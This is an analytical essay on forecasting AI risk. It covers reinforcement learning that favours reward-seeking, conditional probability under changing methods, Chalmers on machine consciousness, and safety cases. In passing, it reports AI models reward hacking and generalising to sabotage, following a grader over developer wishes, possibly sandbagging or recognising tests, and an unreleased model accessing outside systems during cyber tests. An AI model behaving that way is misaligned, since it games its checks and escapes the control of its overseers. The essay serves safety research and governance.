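On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a company has enough compute for 1,000 successful training updates. If it runs them all in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If it divides them evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced up to 100 times. The strategy "work out what the grader checks, and do that" can be reinforced by all 1,000 updates in either case. Developers usually add variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks, but according to the framework, that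 variety can encourage this broader one.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related idea, using an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution. Let s be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if not, and let w be the factor by which training changes that response's probability. The average value of w is 1. Then the share of responses with the trait changes by

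Δ(average s) = Cov(w, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with the trait gain probability. Suppose 20% of responses have the trait, and they succeed 60% of the time, against 40% for the others. The average success rate is 44%. If training multiplies each type's share by its success rate divided by that average, the trait's share grows to 0.20 × 0.60/0.44 ≈ 27% after one round and to 36% after two. Real training moves in much smaller steps.

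The trait doesn't have to cause success for this calculation to hold. In the paper's first experiment, a toy model chose from a fixed set of actions and was rewarded according to the quality of its choice. Traits that merely tended to accompany good actions became more common, and those that accompanied bad actions became rarer. A developer can therefore reinforce a trait that nobody intended to reward.

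Neither piece of work shows that training must favor reward-seeking. Doing what the user wants also works almost everywhere, and if every grader were perfect, it would score just as well, so training wouldn't favor either strategy. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when graders make mistakes, because a model that tracks the grader can score higher by exploiting them. Only the companies can currently measure how often that happens in real training environments.

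### What is left of the imitation argument

Janus's account still holds for models that have only been pretrained, but it is no reason for reassurance about models that companies have then trained with reinforcement learning. Janus does not need to retract anything, because the definition in *Simulators* already covered only models trained to predict.

Imitation also still matters after reinforcement learning. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotage. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same in both cases. The model had probably learned from human writing what sort of character cheats against instructions, and generalised from that.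 Højmark and colleagues caution that telling a model it may cheat can still have unwanted effects.

Belrose and Pope's argument is harder to assess because it already allowed for some reinforcement learning. Their fullest reply to critics, *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, came in February 2024, before any reasoning model existed. Critics had argued that far more goals would lead a model to deceive its trainers than would make it honest, so a model that behaves well in training is probably deceptive. Belrose and Pope replied that, by the same logic, all neural networks should fail on new examples, because far more settings of the weights fit only the training examples than succeed on both. Yet trained networks usually generalise. This is a good answer to the counting argument, but it doesn't address the o3 results, which come from observed behaviour.

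The o3 experiment even supports one of their claims, that developers have powerful ways to shape what a model does. A modest amount of extra training on documents cut the late version's rate of broken promises from 87% to 9%. The training worked by changing the model's beliefs about its grader, and the model followed the grader even when that conflicted with what it had learned about its developer's wishes.

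The evidence is also far from showing the kind of takeover that Belrose and Pope thought improbable. A model that tries to please a grader during a coding task may have no plan that extends beyond the task. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both models that value approval in itself and models that seek it to protect some other aim, and their method can't distinguish the two. The second kind would be far more dangerous, because it would have no reason to keep behaving well once nobody was grading it.

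## How should a probability that assumes today's methods be updated?

Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Anyone who adopted that figure in 2023 would have struggled to revise it when reasoning models appeared, because it combines the risk from the systems of the day and the risk from systems built in other ways into one number. A forecaster who estimates the two risks separately knows which estimate to change when new evidence arrives.

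### Splitting the number

Let X be the event in question and C the statement that the condition still holds, so that "not C" means the methods have changed. If X happens, it happens either with C true or with C false, and never both, so

P(X) = P(X and C) + P(X and not C).

P(X|C) means the probability of X if C is true, and by definition P(X and C) = P(X|C)P(C). Treating the other term the same way gives

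P(X) = P(X|C)P(C) + P(X|not C)P(not C).

An expert judgment that assumes today's methods gives only P(X|C), the probability of X if those methods remain in use. People who treat it as P(X) are assuming either that the methods won't change or that a change wouldn't affect the probability of X.

Here is an invented example. X is the event that, on a given future date, the leading AI model can hide a harmful plan from its monitors. A forecaster gives X a 2% chance if developers still use today's methods and 25% if they don't, and she expects a 30% chance of a change each year. For one year ahead,

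P(X) = 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.014 + 0.075 = 8.9%.

The chance that today's methods last two years is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so for two years ahead,

P(X) = 0.02 × 0.49 + 0.25 × 0.51 = 13.7%.

The estimate climbs towards 25% as the date moves further away, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

Most of the one-year figure comes from the second term. If testers proved that none of today's models can do X, the first term would fall to zero, but the total would fall only from 8.9% to 7.5%, and more testing of those models could not lower it further. Starting from 8.9%, halving the yearly chance of a change in methods would lower the total to about 5.5%, and research that cut the risk under new methods from 25% to 10% would lower it to 4.4%.

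The 7.5% floor is based on the assumption that tests of today's models provide no evidence about later ones. Developers mostly add to old methods, so some results probably carry over, and good results would then lower the 25% as well. But the forecaster has to explain why a particular result carries over.

### The same formula for flawed arguments

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this decomposition to calculations of catastrophic risk, replacing C with A, the statement that the argument behind a calculation is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, but thinks that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total, which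 is about a thousand times the report's figure.

Such gaps occur in practice. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance of a mistake in the physics is far larger than that.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that this is true in general, but when the original estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Their reply also applies to reassurances about AI, which usually come with low probabilities, but not to a forecaster who thinks today's methods are very dangerous, because a change in methods could lower her estimate.

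A flaw in an argument is there from the day someone writes it, but a condition that holds today can fail next year, so the probability that it has failed, P(not C), grows with time. Conditions are also easier to monitor, because a change of method is often public, while a flaw stays hidden until someone finds it.

### Revising the estimate when news arrives

The update is simplest when the forecaster learns that the methods have changed. Her estimate for X then rises from 8.9% to 25%, the figure she had already written down for that case. Her 2% estimate no longer applies, because it assumed today's methods.

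Next, suppose X happens and people disagree about whether the system that did it counts as a new kind. Of the 8.9% she gave to X, 7.5 points came from new methods, so the chance that the methods had changed rises from 30% to

0.075 / 0.089 ≈ 84%.

That is about 5.4 to 1 in favour of a change, before she learns anything about how developers built the system. If the developers then publish a description that is five times as likely for a system of the old kind as for one of a new kind, the odds fall to roughly even.

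X should also make her less confident in the 2%. Suppose she got that figure by averaging a 95% chance that the risk under the old methods was 1% with a 5% chance that it was 21%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, gives a result that depends on what she knows.

| What she knows about the methods when X happens | Chance that the old methods carried the 21% risk | Revised risk under the old methods |
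|---|---|---|
| They hadn't changed | 53% | 11.5% |
| Disputed | 12% | 3.5% |
| They had changed | 5% | 2% |

In the bottom row, the claim is void. In the middle row, the judgment loses some credit even though nobody can settle whether its condition held. The condition, the 25% and the 30% all have to be recorded in advance. Otherwise, someone defending the 2% could raise the 25% and the 30% afterwards.

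In the last case, the methods change and X doesn't happen. This is evidence only about the new methods, so the 2% stays the same. If her 25% was an even split between a risk of 5% and a risk of 45%, one careful round of tests without X lowers it to about 20%. A weak round of tests should lower it less.

Most changes are partial, and "not C" then covers cases with very different risks. The forecaster can list them separately:

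| Case after one year | Probability | Risk of X | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant change | 70% | 2% | 1.4 points |
| Much more reinforcement learning, same architecture | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| New architecture | 10% | 55% | 5.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 8.9 points |

The 25% is a weighted average of 10% and 55%, with the 10% counted twice as heavily. If she hears that developers have changed only the training, she should lower her estimate to 10%.

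When she can't tell which row a new system belongs in, she can take a weighted average of the rows' probabilities. If a model loops a few of its layers, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that this makes no difference to X, her estimate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 55% = 23.2%. The 60% is her confidence that the old reasoning still applies, not the share of the system that stayed the same, because one small new part can remove the whole basis for a reassurance. An average always lies between the values that go into it, so it can't represent a case where two changes together are more dangerous than either alone. A combination like that needs its own row.

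### Where the numbers can come from

The rate of past changes gives a first estimate of P(not C). Scaled pretraining arrived around 2020, and four more major changes followed in about six and a half years, counting the looping reported in Astra, or about 0.6 a year. If changes arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. Because this estimate is based on only four events, its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 15% to 80%.

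The rate also depends on the claim. For a judgment that assumes only the standard transformer, one relevant change has been reported among leading models since 2017, which suggests a rate of about 10% a year. The assumptions behind a judgment about how people use AI would have stopped holding more often. So a forecaster has to decide which changes matter to her claim before she counts them.

Ord and colleagues had a similar problem estimating P(not A), and used retraction rates to do it. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treated this estimate as a lower bound, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Counts of announced changes in AI are also a lower bound, because developers keep many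 of their methods secret.

Experts could estimate the probability of X under both current and new methods if asked, but the large surveys of AI researchers didn't separate the two, which is part of why their revisions are hard to interpret. A better questionnaire would ask for P(C), the probability that methods change by a given date, along with P(X|C), P(X|not C) and, separately, P(X). The answers could then be checked against each other. For example, someone who gives 30% to a change and 25% to X after it can't consistently give only 5% to X overall, because X must be at least 30% × 25% = 7.5% likely.

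Research prototypes are evidence about which changes are coming. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes several families of looped models, including small networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly refining an answer and models that run until their internal state stops changing. This much activity makes a change more likely, but it is little evidence of when the change will come. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, trace the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2019, seven years before the reports about Astra.

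Prototypes are more useful for estimating P(X|not C), because researchers can test them before any company adopts the design. But the two looped models that Wang and Reid studied have 2.6 and 3.5 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

When nobody has a good estimate of P(X|not C), it helps to work backwards from the decision. In the invented example, if a company will accept a total risk of 5% and the first term contributes 1.4 percentage points, the risk under new methods would have to be below 0.036 / 0.30 = 12%. The company can then ask whether it has any grounds for believing the risk is that low. Ord and colleagues used the same approach for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and only one safety argument in 10,000 contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They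 saw no basis for such confidence without further argument.

### Changes nobody has thought of

A table of possible changes can only include the ones its author has imagined. Ord and colleagues mention Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, and no one in his position could have listed it as a possible source of error.

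The philosopher Kyle Stanford built a general argument on cases like this. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, calls this eliminative inference and notes that it pervades science. It is reliable only if the scientists considered all the plausible rivals. Stanford argues that they usually hadn't, because later generations accepted theories that earlier ones had never conceived of. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, explain that he sees no reason to think today's scientists have succeeded where their predecessors failed.

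People who offer reassurances about future AI often rely on eliminative inference too. They list the developments that could undermine safety, argue that each is unlikely, and conclude that safety will last. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues listed four threats to readable reasoning but left out ordinary growth in pretraining, which turned out to matter.

According to Buonocore and colleagues, Juha Saatsi thinks Stanford's argument isn't as new as it looks. Other critics say that even if individual scientists overlook alternatives, science as a whole may not. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) examines this second criticism.

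The distinction between individuals and a field matters a good deal for AI because most of its big changes used ideas that somebody had already published. Minsky and Papert had considered and dismissed networks with many layers, and looped transformers were in the literature for years before a leading company reportedly used one. The field lacked knowledge of which ideas would work at scale, which is a milder problem than Kelvin's. A forecaster can reduce it by asking people from many parts of the field what they are working on, and by not ruling out an idea just because it has failed so far.

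Some surprises will remain, and ordinary Bayesian rules don't cover them. Under those rules, one can revise a probability on learning that something is true only if one had considered it before. Philosophers call it "growing awareness" when somebody first thinks of a possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the old possibilities should then keep their relative probabilities, a principle known as reverse Bayesianism.

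Suppose the forecaster with the 70%, 20% and 10% rows hears of a kind of training she had never imagined, and gives it 10%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the old rows shrink in proportion, to 63%, 18% and 9%. The principle gives no reason to choose 10% for the new row over 2% or 30%. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that it leaves the new probabilities partly undetermined, and they add an assumption to narrow them down.

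In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the usual advice, to change only the beliefs that new information affects, can be extended to such cases. They argue that the old proportions shouldn't always be kept, and in a talk on the paper Stefánsson said they defend a more restricted principle instead. The proportions should change, for instance, if the new training method would appeal mainly to companies that otherwise wouldn't have changed anything. Its 10% should then come entirely out of the "no change" row, leaving 60%, 20% and 10%.

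In this example, the dispute hardly affects the answer. If the new method carries a 40% risk of X, the total is 12.0% under reverse Bayesianism and 12.7% under the alternative. The share and the risk she assigns to the new method matter much more, and neither principle specifies them.

Another approach is to include a "catch-all" row from the start for any change not listed. Many philosophers consider such propositions defective because it is hard to say how likely any piece of evidence would be if "something else" were true. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends them and argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle growing awareness as the refinement of possibilities a person already had. A forecaster who had kept 5% for unlisted changes could give 3 of those percentage points to the new method and keep 2 for further surprises, without changing any other probability.

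"Not C" is a catch-all that covers every change of method, imagined or not, which is a good reason to use the two-part formula even when a longer table is available. P(X|not C) is still hard to estimate, because nobody can analyse how an unimagined method would work. The best available guide is how often past surprises overturned claims of the same kind. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* concludes that rationality constrains how people revise their beliefs on becoming aware of new possibilities much less than it constrains how they respond to evidence. Sensible people can therefore disagree about the catch-all, so a decision that depends on its exact value is fragile.

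### Chalmers on conscious machines

Few published judgments about AI give separate numbers for current and future methods, but *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) does. Chalmers uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, such as seeing or feeling something.

Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, discussed six things that consciousness might require and that current models seemed to lack:

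- biology
- senses and a body
- models of the world and of oneself
- recurrent processing, in which information flows back as well as forwards
- a global workspace, a limited store whose contents are available to many specialised parts of a system
- unified agency, meaning stable goals and beliefs

He thought that, on mainstream assumptions, each had at least a one in three chance of being necessary. If the six were independent, the chance that none is necessary would be at most (2/3)⁶, or about 8.8%. They aren't independent, which raises the figure, but there may also be requirements nobody has thought of, his "unknown X's", which lower it. He settled on "somewhere under 10 percent" for the GPT models of the time.

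He also considered future extended models, which he called LLM+. He gave a probability of more than 50% that sophisticated systems with senses, embodiment, recurrence and the other properties on the list except biology would arrive within a decade, and at least 50% that they would be conscious if they did. Multiplying the two gives 25% or more. This is a floor because it is only the second term of the formula, which leaves out systems that lack one of the properties but are conscious anyway.

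Chalmers warned against taking the numbers seriously, and said his own views were somewhat more favourable to machine consciousness than mainstream ones. In an afterword from July 2023, he added that progress had been faster than expected and that his predictions might be conservative. The decade he had in mind runs until about 2032, so it is too early to check the predictions.

He drew partly on surveys, including one from 2020 in which philosophers answered separate questions about present and future systems. About 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI was conscious, and 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI would be. An expert survey can evidently separate the two questions, although these philosophers gave opinions rather than probabilities.

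His two estimates cover systems with none of the properties and systems with nearly all of them, but the listed reasons help to estimate the cases in between. Under the simplified calculation, a model that gains only recurrence has five possible obstacles left, and the upper limit on its chance of being conscious rises from 8.8% to (2/3)⁵, or 13.2%. If there is only a 50% chance that the new feature is the right sort of recurrence, averaging the two limits gives 11%, which is barely a change with numbers this rough. A model with three of the six properties would have a limit of about 30%.

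### Does looping count as recurrence?

Chalmers worried that information flows through ordinary transformers in one direction, whereas several theories of consciousness give feedback a central role. He also worried that these models lack internal states that persist over time. He asked for "genuine recurrence and genuine memory" and expected recurrence to play a growing part in language models.

A looped transformer addresses at most the first worry, because looping alone doesn't carry an internal state from one word to the next. It is also unclear whether looping provides the right kind of feedback. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recurrence in an algorithm from recurrence in a physical system. In the brain, higher and lower visual areas influence each other at the same moment. A deep enough one-way network can compute the same results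 without this mutual influence.

If only the algorithm matters, a model that runs 12 layers four times is equivalent to a 48-layer model with repeated weights, so it is hard to see why only one of them would be conscious. If physical feedback matters, a loop that a chip runs one step at a time probably doesn't provide it. Looping would still count as evidence of consciousness on Chandaria and colleagues' checklist, which includes algorithmic recurrence. They leave open whether designs with genuine recurrence and persistent states would do better than current transformers.

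Another of Chalmers's reasons weakened without any change in architecture. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* reported that Claude had developed a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that it can report on and can change when asked. Anthropic hadn't designed these patterns, and they can be active even when the model doesn't write the word. Chalmers's figure for current models therefore needed revising because of new evidence about how they work, which a forecaster who watched only for new methods would have missed.

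Anthropic invited a commentary from Stanislas Dehaene, who did much to develop the workspace theory in neuroscience, and Lionel Naccache. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), found "several points of close similarity" to the human workspace. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reproduced the finding on another model, but Chandaria and colleagues report that he prefers to call it a working memory. The blog post *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* rejects the method altogether, calling the patterns an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness.

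The brain's workspace is thought to depend on feedback, so Wang and Reid checked whether looping makes a difference. They applied Anthropic's technique to two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, and to an ordinary one, and found workspace-like patterns in all three. In one test, the prompt mentioned the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", and they looked for the unspoken concept "Italy". They found it inside Ouro's loops, but their method couldn't follow it from one loop to the next. Ouro's training forces each loop to end in a state that can be turned into words, and the next loop rebuilds the concept. Huginn, which had no such training, carried its content forward through all sixteen repetitions.

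Wang and Reid make no claim about consciousness. Their results suggest that looping changes how a model maintains a workspace, but that a model can have a workspace without looping. This weakens the case for treating the arrival of looped models as a threshold, at least for people who judge by function. Someone who thinks a workspace has to run on physical feedback can accept every measurement without changing their view.

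Consciousness researchers don't agree on how likely it is that AI is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues built a Bayesian model that combines confidence in different theories with evidence about a system. Its estimates for current language models range from below 1% to about 80%, and they stress that this shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and isn't a measured range. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, calls both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" dubious. According to the newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, Chalmers now argues that no available test can settle the matter and that the evidence on both sides is weak. Because the theories differ so much, most people's estimates should change much less when they learn that a new model loops its layers than when they change their minds about which theory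 is right.

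## How should a safety case treat an assumption tied to today's methods?

Before releasing a model, a company has to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. Developers increasingly support these decisions with safety cases, but many premises in those cases hold only for systems built with today's methods.

### How a safety case fits together

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough", which in the paper's example means the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks this objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence such as test results supports the smallest claims. The scope sets the limits within which the case holds. It describes the architecture,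 the training and the people who will have access, lists the developer's assumptions, and specifies which later changes would require a new version of the case.

Under a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convincingly argues that it is safe. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. Buhl and colleagues admit there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

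Developers can argue for safety in several ways, and each relies on different assumptions about methods. An inability argument depends on how well testers can draw out a model's abilities. A control argument claims that safeguards would stop a model that tried to do harm, and it may depend on people being able to read the model's reasoning. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use inability arguments, but they think developers will have to switch to other kinds as models gain dangerous capabilities.

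An assumption about methods belongs in the scope, but it also has to appear beside each step that relies on it, so that readers can tell which claims are affected if it fails. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who wants to claim that a model is bad at finding security flaws, but can show only that it fails a set of tests. Failing the tests supports the claim only if they resemble the real work, so the template attaches that assumption to the step. It also records defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, such as the temptation for testers to choose tasks that the model does badly.

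A safety case should specify the kind of training it assumes as well as the amount. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an imaginary developer leaves one buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompts and surrounding software, and another for gains from additional training, with 10% of pretraining compute as the yardstick. The developer must write a new case once the buffers are used up. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 added only about 5% to the chip time, so a 10% limit would not have required a new case despite the large gain.

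### Which steps of the cyber template depend on current methods?

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model can't give attackers dangerous help. Its main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They didn't use a numerical limit because they thought nobody could yet measure the risk reliably enough.

The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer describes specific risks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a person without technical expertise might use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, typically "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Finally, the developer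 reports the results and shows that the testers tried hard enough.

Goemans and colleagues don't mark which steps depend on current methods, but most of them do.

| Step | What the developer claims | How it depends on today's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks | Monitoring will reveal them in time to respond | New abilities must spread slowly enough for people to react |
| Choice of risks | A model that can't help with the easiest attacks can't help with harder ones | Models must find hard what people find hard |
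| Test tasks | A model that fails the exercises would fail at real attacks | The link may hold only for the kinds of model that researchers have studied |
| Pass marks | Scores correspond to levels of human skill | Hardly at all, since the comparison is with people |
| Test set-up | The tests cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Attackers must use the tools and agent software that testers know about |
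| Elicitation | The testers drew out the model's full ability | "Full" means as much as known techniques can draw out |
| Sandbagging | The model didn't fail on purpose | Models must lack the ability to deceive testers, and abilities must grow smoothly |

The elicitation step has the most serious gap. Under the strictest standard in the template, testers stop when no known technique would predictably bring a large improvement. The template assumes, without evidence, that testers can miss an ability only if they weren't thorough or the model was sandbagging. They can also miss one because the technique that would reveal it hasn't been invented yet. A team that tested a model thoroughly in August 2024 could not have allowed for the reasoning training that OpenAI revealed in September.

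As a partial remedy, Goemans and colleagues propose setting the pass marks low enough that a later improvement still leaves the model short of a dangerous level. This works if improvements are small or the margin is generous. They also suggest watching public leaderboards for new techniques, though they concede that some people will keep their improvements secret.

A developer now needs fresh evidence for the sandbagging step. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that leading models could deceive their testers by sandbagging, but researchers have since found that some models recognise when they are being tested. The choice of risks is also open to doubt, because how hard a task is for people doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for models, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's early mistakes in the river-crossing puzzles showed.

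A change of methods would weaken the part on novel attacks least, because that part makes no claim about what a model can't do. It relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues note that this approach could fail because harm could come faster than anyone can respond, especially with open models, which a developer can't recall, or because developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

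Goemans and colleagues suggest that future safety cases could attach a probability to each claim. If a developer were 95% sure of each of the seven steps, and the steps were independent, the chance that all seven held would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. But a new training method could undermine the choice of risks, the test tasks, the set-up and the elicitation at once. A developer should therefore record "no major new training method" as one shared assumption and link it to every step that depends on it.

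### Relying on continuity or hedging against change

A developer also has to decide how far to prepare for methods that nobody uses yet. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly relies on a "current paradigm continuation assumption", that today's approach will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. It defines the paradigm by three ideas: increasing computation and data, using them for learning and search, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently.

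They consider two ways the assumption could fail. Progress could stall, or a different approach could take over. They argue against a stall on the grounds that computation, data and better algorithms have driven progress so far and can plausibly keep growing at historical rates for five years. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year. They cite a study that found a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, would be technically feasible by 2030.

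They cite the money, equipment and skills already committed to the current approach as reasons to doubt that another approach will take over. They expect companies to have little reason to invest in alternatives while the current one keeps working, and they know of no rival that comes close. But they also argue that if training costs keep rising, companies will have more reason to look for something cheaper.

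If progress stalls, much of DeepMind's safety research will become less relevant, but so will the dangers it addresses. If a new approach to AI takes over, many of DeepMind's plans "will no longer be appropriate", and it will have to rethink its approach to safety from the beginning.

The assumption has held so far. Reasoning models, agents and looped transformers all still rely on large-scale learning. But Shah and colleagues define the paradigm so broadly that the assumption would be hard to violate. Their two examples of a violation are systems that barely learn and human minds copied into computers. A safety method could stop working long before either existed.

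Shah and colleagues also make a narrower assumption that is already in question. They put off work on goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it reasons and forms new concepts during use. One reason was that current architectures give up long sequential reasoning in exchange for efficient training. They thought that reasoning powerful enough to cause drift might therefore require "significant architectural innovation". A looped transformer adds sequential computation, which weakens this reason but not the broad assumption.

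Another reason for waiting was that models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples, which the ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to test. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think has since done well on the second version of those puzzles, although the leading models failed almost completely on the third when it came out. DeepMind therefore has grounds to review its decision to wait, though none of this shows that goal drift is happening. Shah and colleagues recommended monitoring this learning ability but didn't name a score that would prompt a review.

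Gauthier (2018) made an earlier case for hedging in *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, warning of a "paradigmatic gap" between the systems that safety researchers study and the ones that will eventually be dangerous. He compared AI safety to public health in the 1890s, when New York had over 100,000 working horses. Their manure spread typhoid, and a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Cars solved that problem by replacing the horses, but they created new ones, including exhaust fumes and drunk driving.

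Gauthier concluded from this that a problem that looks urgent may disappear along with the technology that caused it, and that a problem may outlast its solution. Collisions were a danger in both periods, but airbags and stop lights have nothing to do with controlling a runaway horse. He listed ideas he expected to be mostly obsolete within decades, including reinforcement learning, learning by gradual adjustment of weights, and the separation of training from use. Eight years later, reinforcement learning and gradual adjustment matter more than ever. His forecast has decades left to run, but so far the evidence favours DeepMind's broad bet.

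Several reviewers of Gauthier's post replied that safety research might carry over to new methods. He agreed about the most philosophical work but wasn't convinced about technical work. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* records that Jan Leike and a colleague used his post to examine the assumptions behind their own research. That research focuses on problems that researchers can study in current systems and expect to find in advanced ones.

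Gauthier also wrote that wherever a basic assumption might fail, a technical solution must work whether or not the assumption holds. That standard is too strict, because it would rule out reading a model's reasoning, which is useful for as long as the reasoning stays readable. Developers can use such methods if they also watch for changes in the conditions the methods depend on and have a fallback. One part of DeepMind's plan already provides a fallback by treating the model as an untrusted insider and restricting what it can access, which works against many kinds of model.

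Hedging is easier when a developer knows which changes would break each safety method. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* distinguishes paradigms of artefact, the kinds of system people build, from paradigms of technique, the ways they build them. Access restrictions depend mainly on the kind of system, since an agent with a command line needs tighter limits than a chatbot. Reading a model's reasoning also depends on the technique, which can change while the product stays the same, for example from an ordinary network to a looped one.

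### Keeping the case up to date

Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document. The developer sketches it while designing the system, completes it before release and then keeps checking it against what happens in use. For example, if the case assumes that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the share it actually refuses. The developer also decides in advance which events will require an update, such as the discovery of a new way to get around the safeguards.

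Doing this by hand is slow and expensive. In December 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases", which software helps to keep up to date. Their approach comes from self-driving cars. Each important claim gets a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a limit, and the argument is stored in a form a computer can check. When a measurement crosses its limit, the system shows which claims are affected, and people revise them. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on the cyber template.

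Automatic monitoring suits assumptions about things that can be measured, such as a refusal rate. It can't detect a change that no indicator covers. An automatic system might have raised an alarm when a model's test scores jumped, but someone would still have had to notice that reasoning training made the old tests less informative.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires part of this of developers who sign it. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. Other grounds for an update include further training, new tools, more computation during use and serious incidents.

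Unlike the laws' compute thresholds, the code thus requires developers to state when their reassurances lapse. But it covers only "reasonably foreseeable" changes, and the most troublesome changes may be those nobody foresaw. A regular deadline for review helps with those. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company will meet the European and Californian rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

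Some developers also publish the premises behind their risk assessments. In October 2025, Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, mainly because the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being noticed, according to the report. The second claim is an inability argument, so Anthropic would need new evidence for it with each more capable model.

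In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

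*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes OpenAI's procedure for safety cases. The training team writes the case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone else then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. The senior leaders who review the case include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff discover a new problem that may invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, they must immediately start the plan for pausing every affected run.

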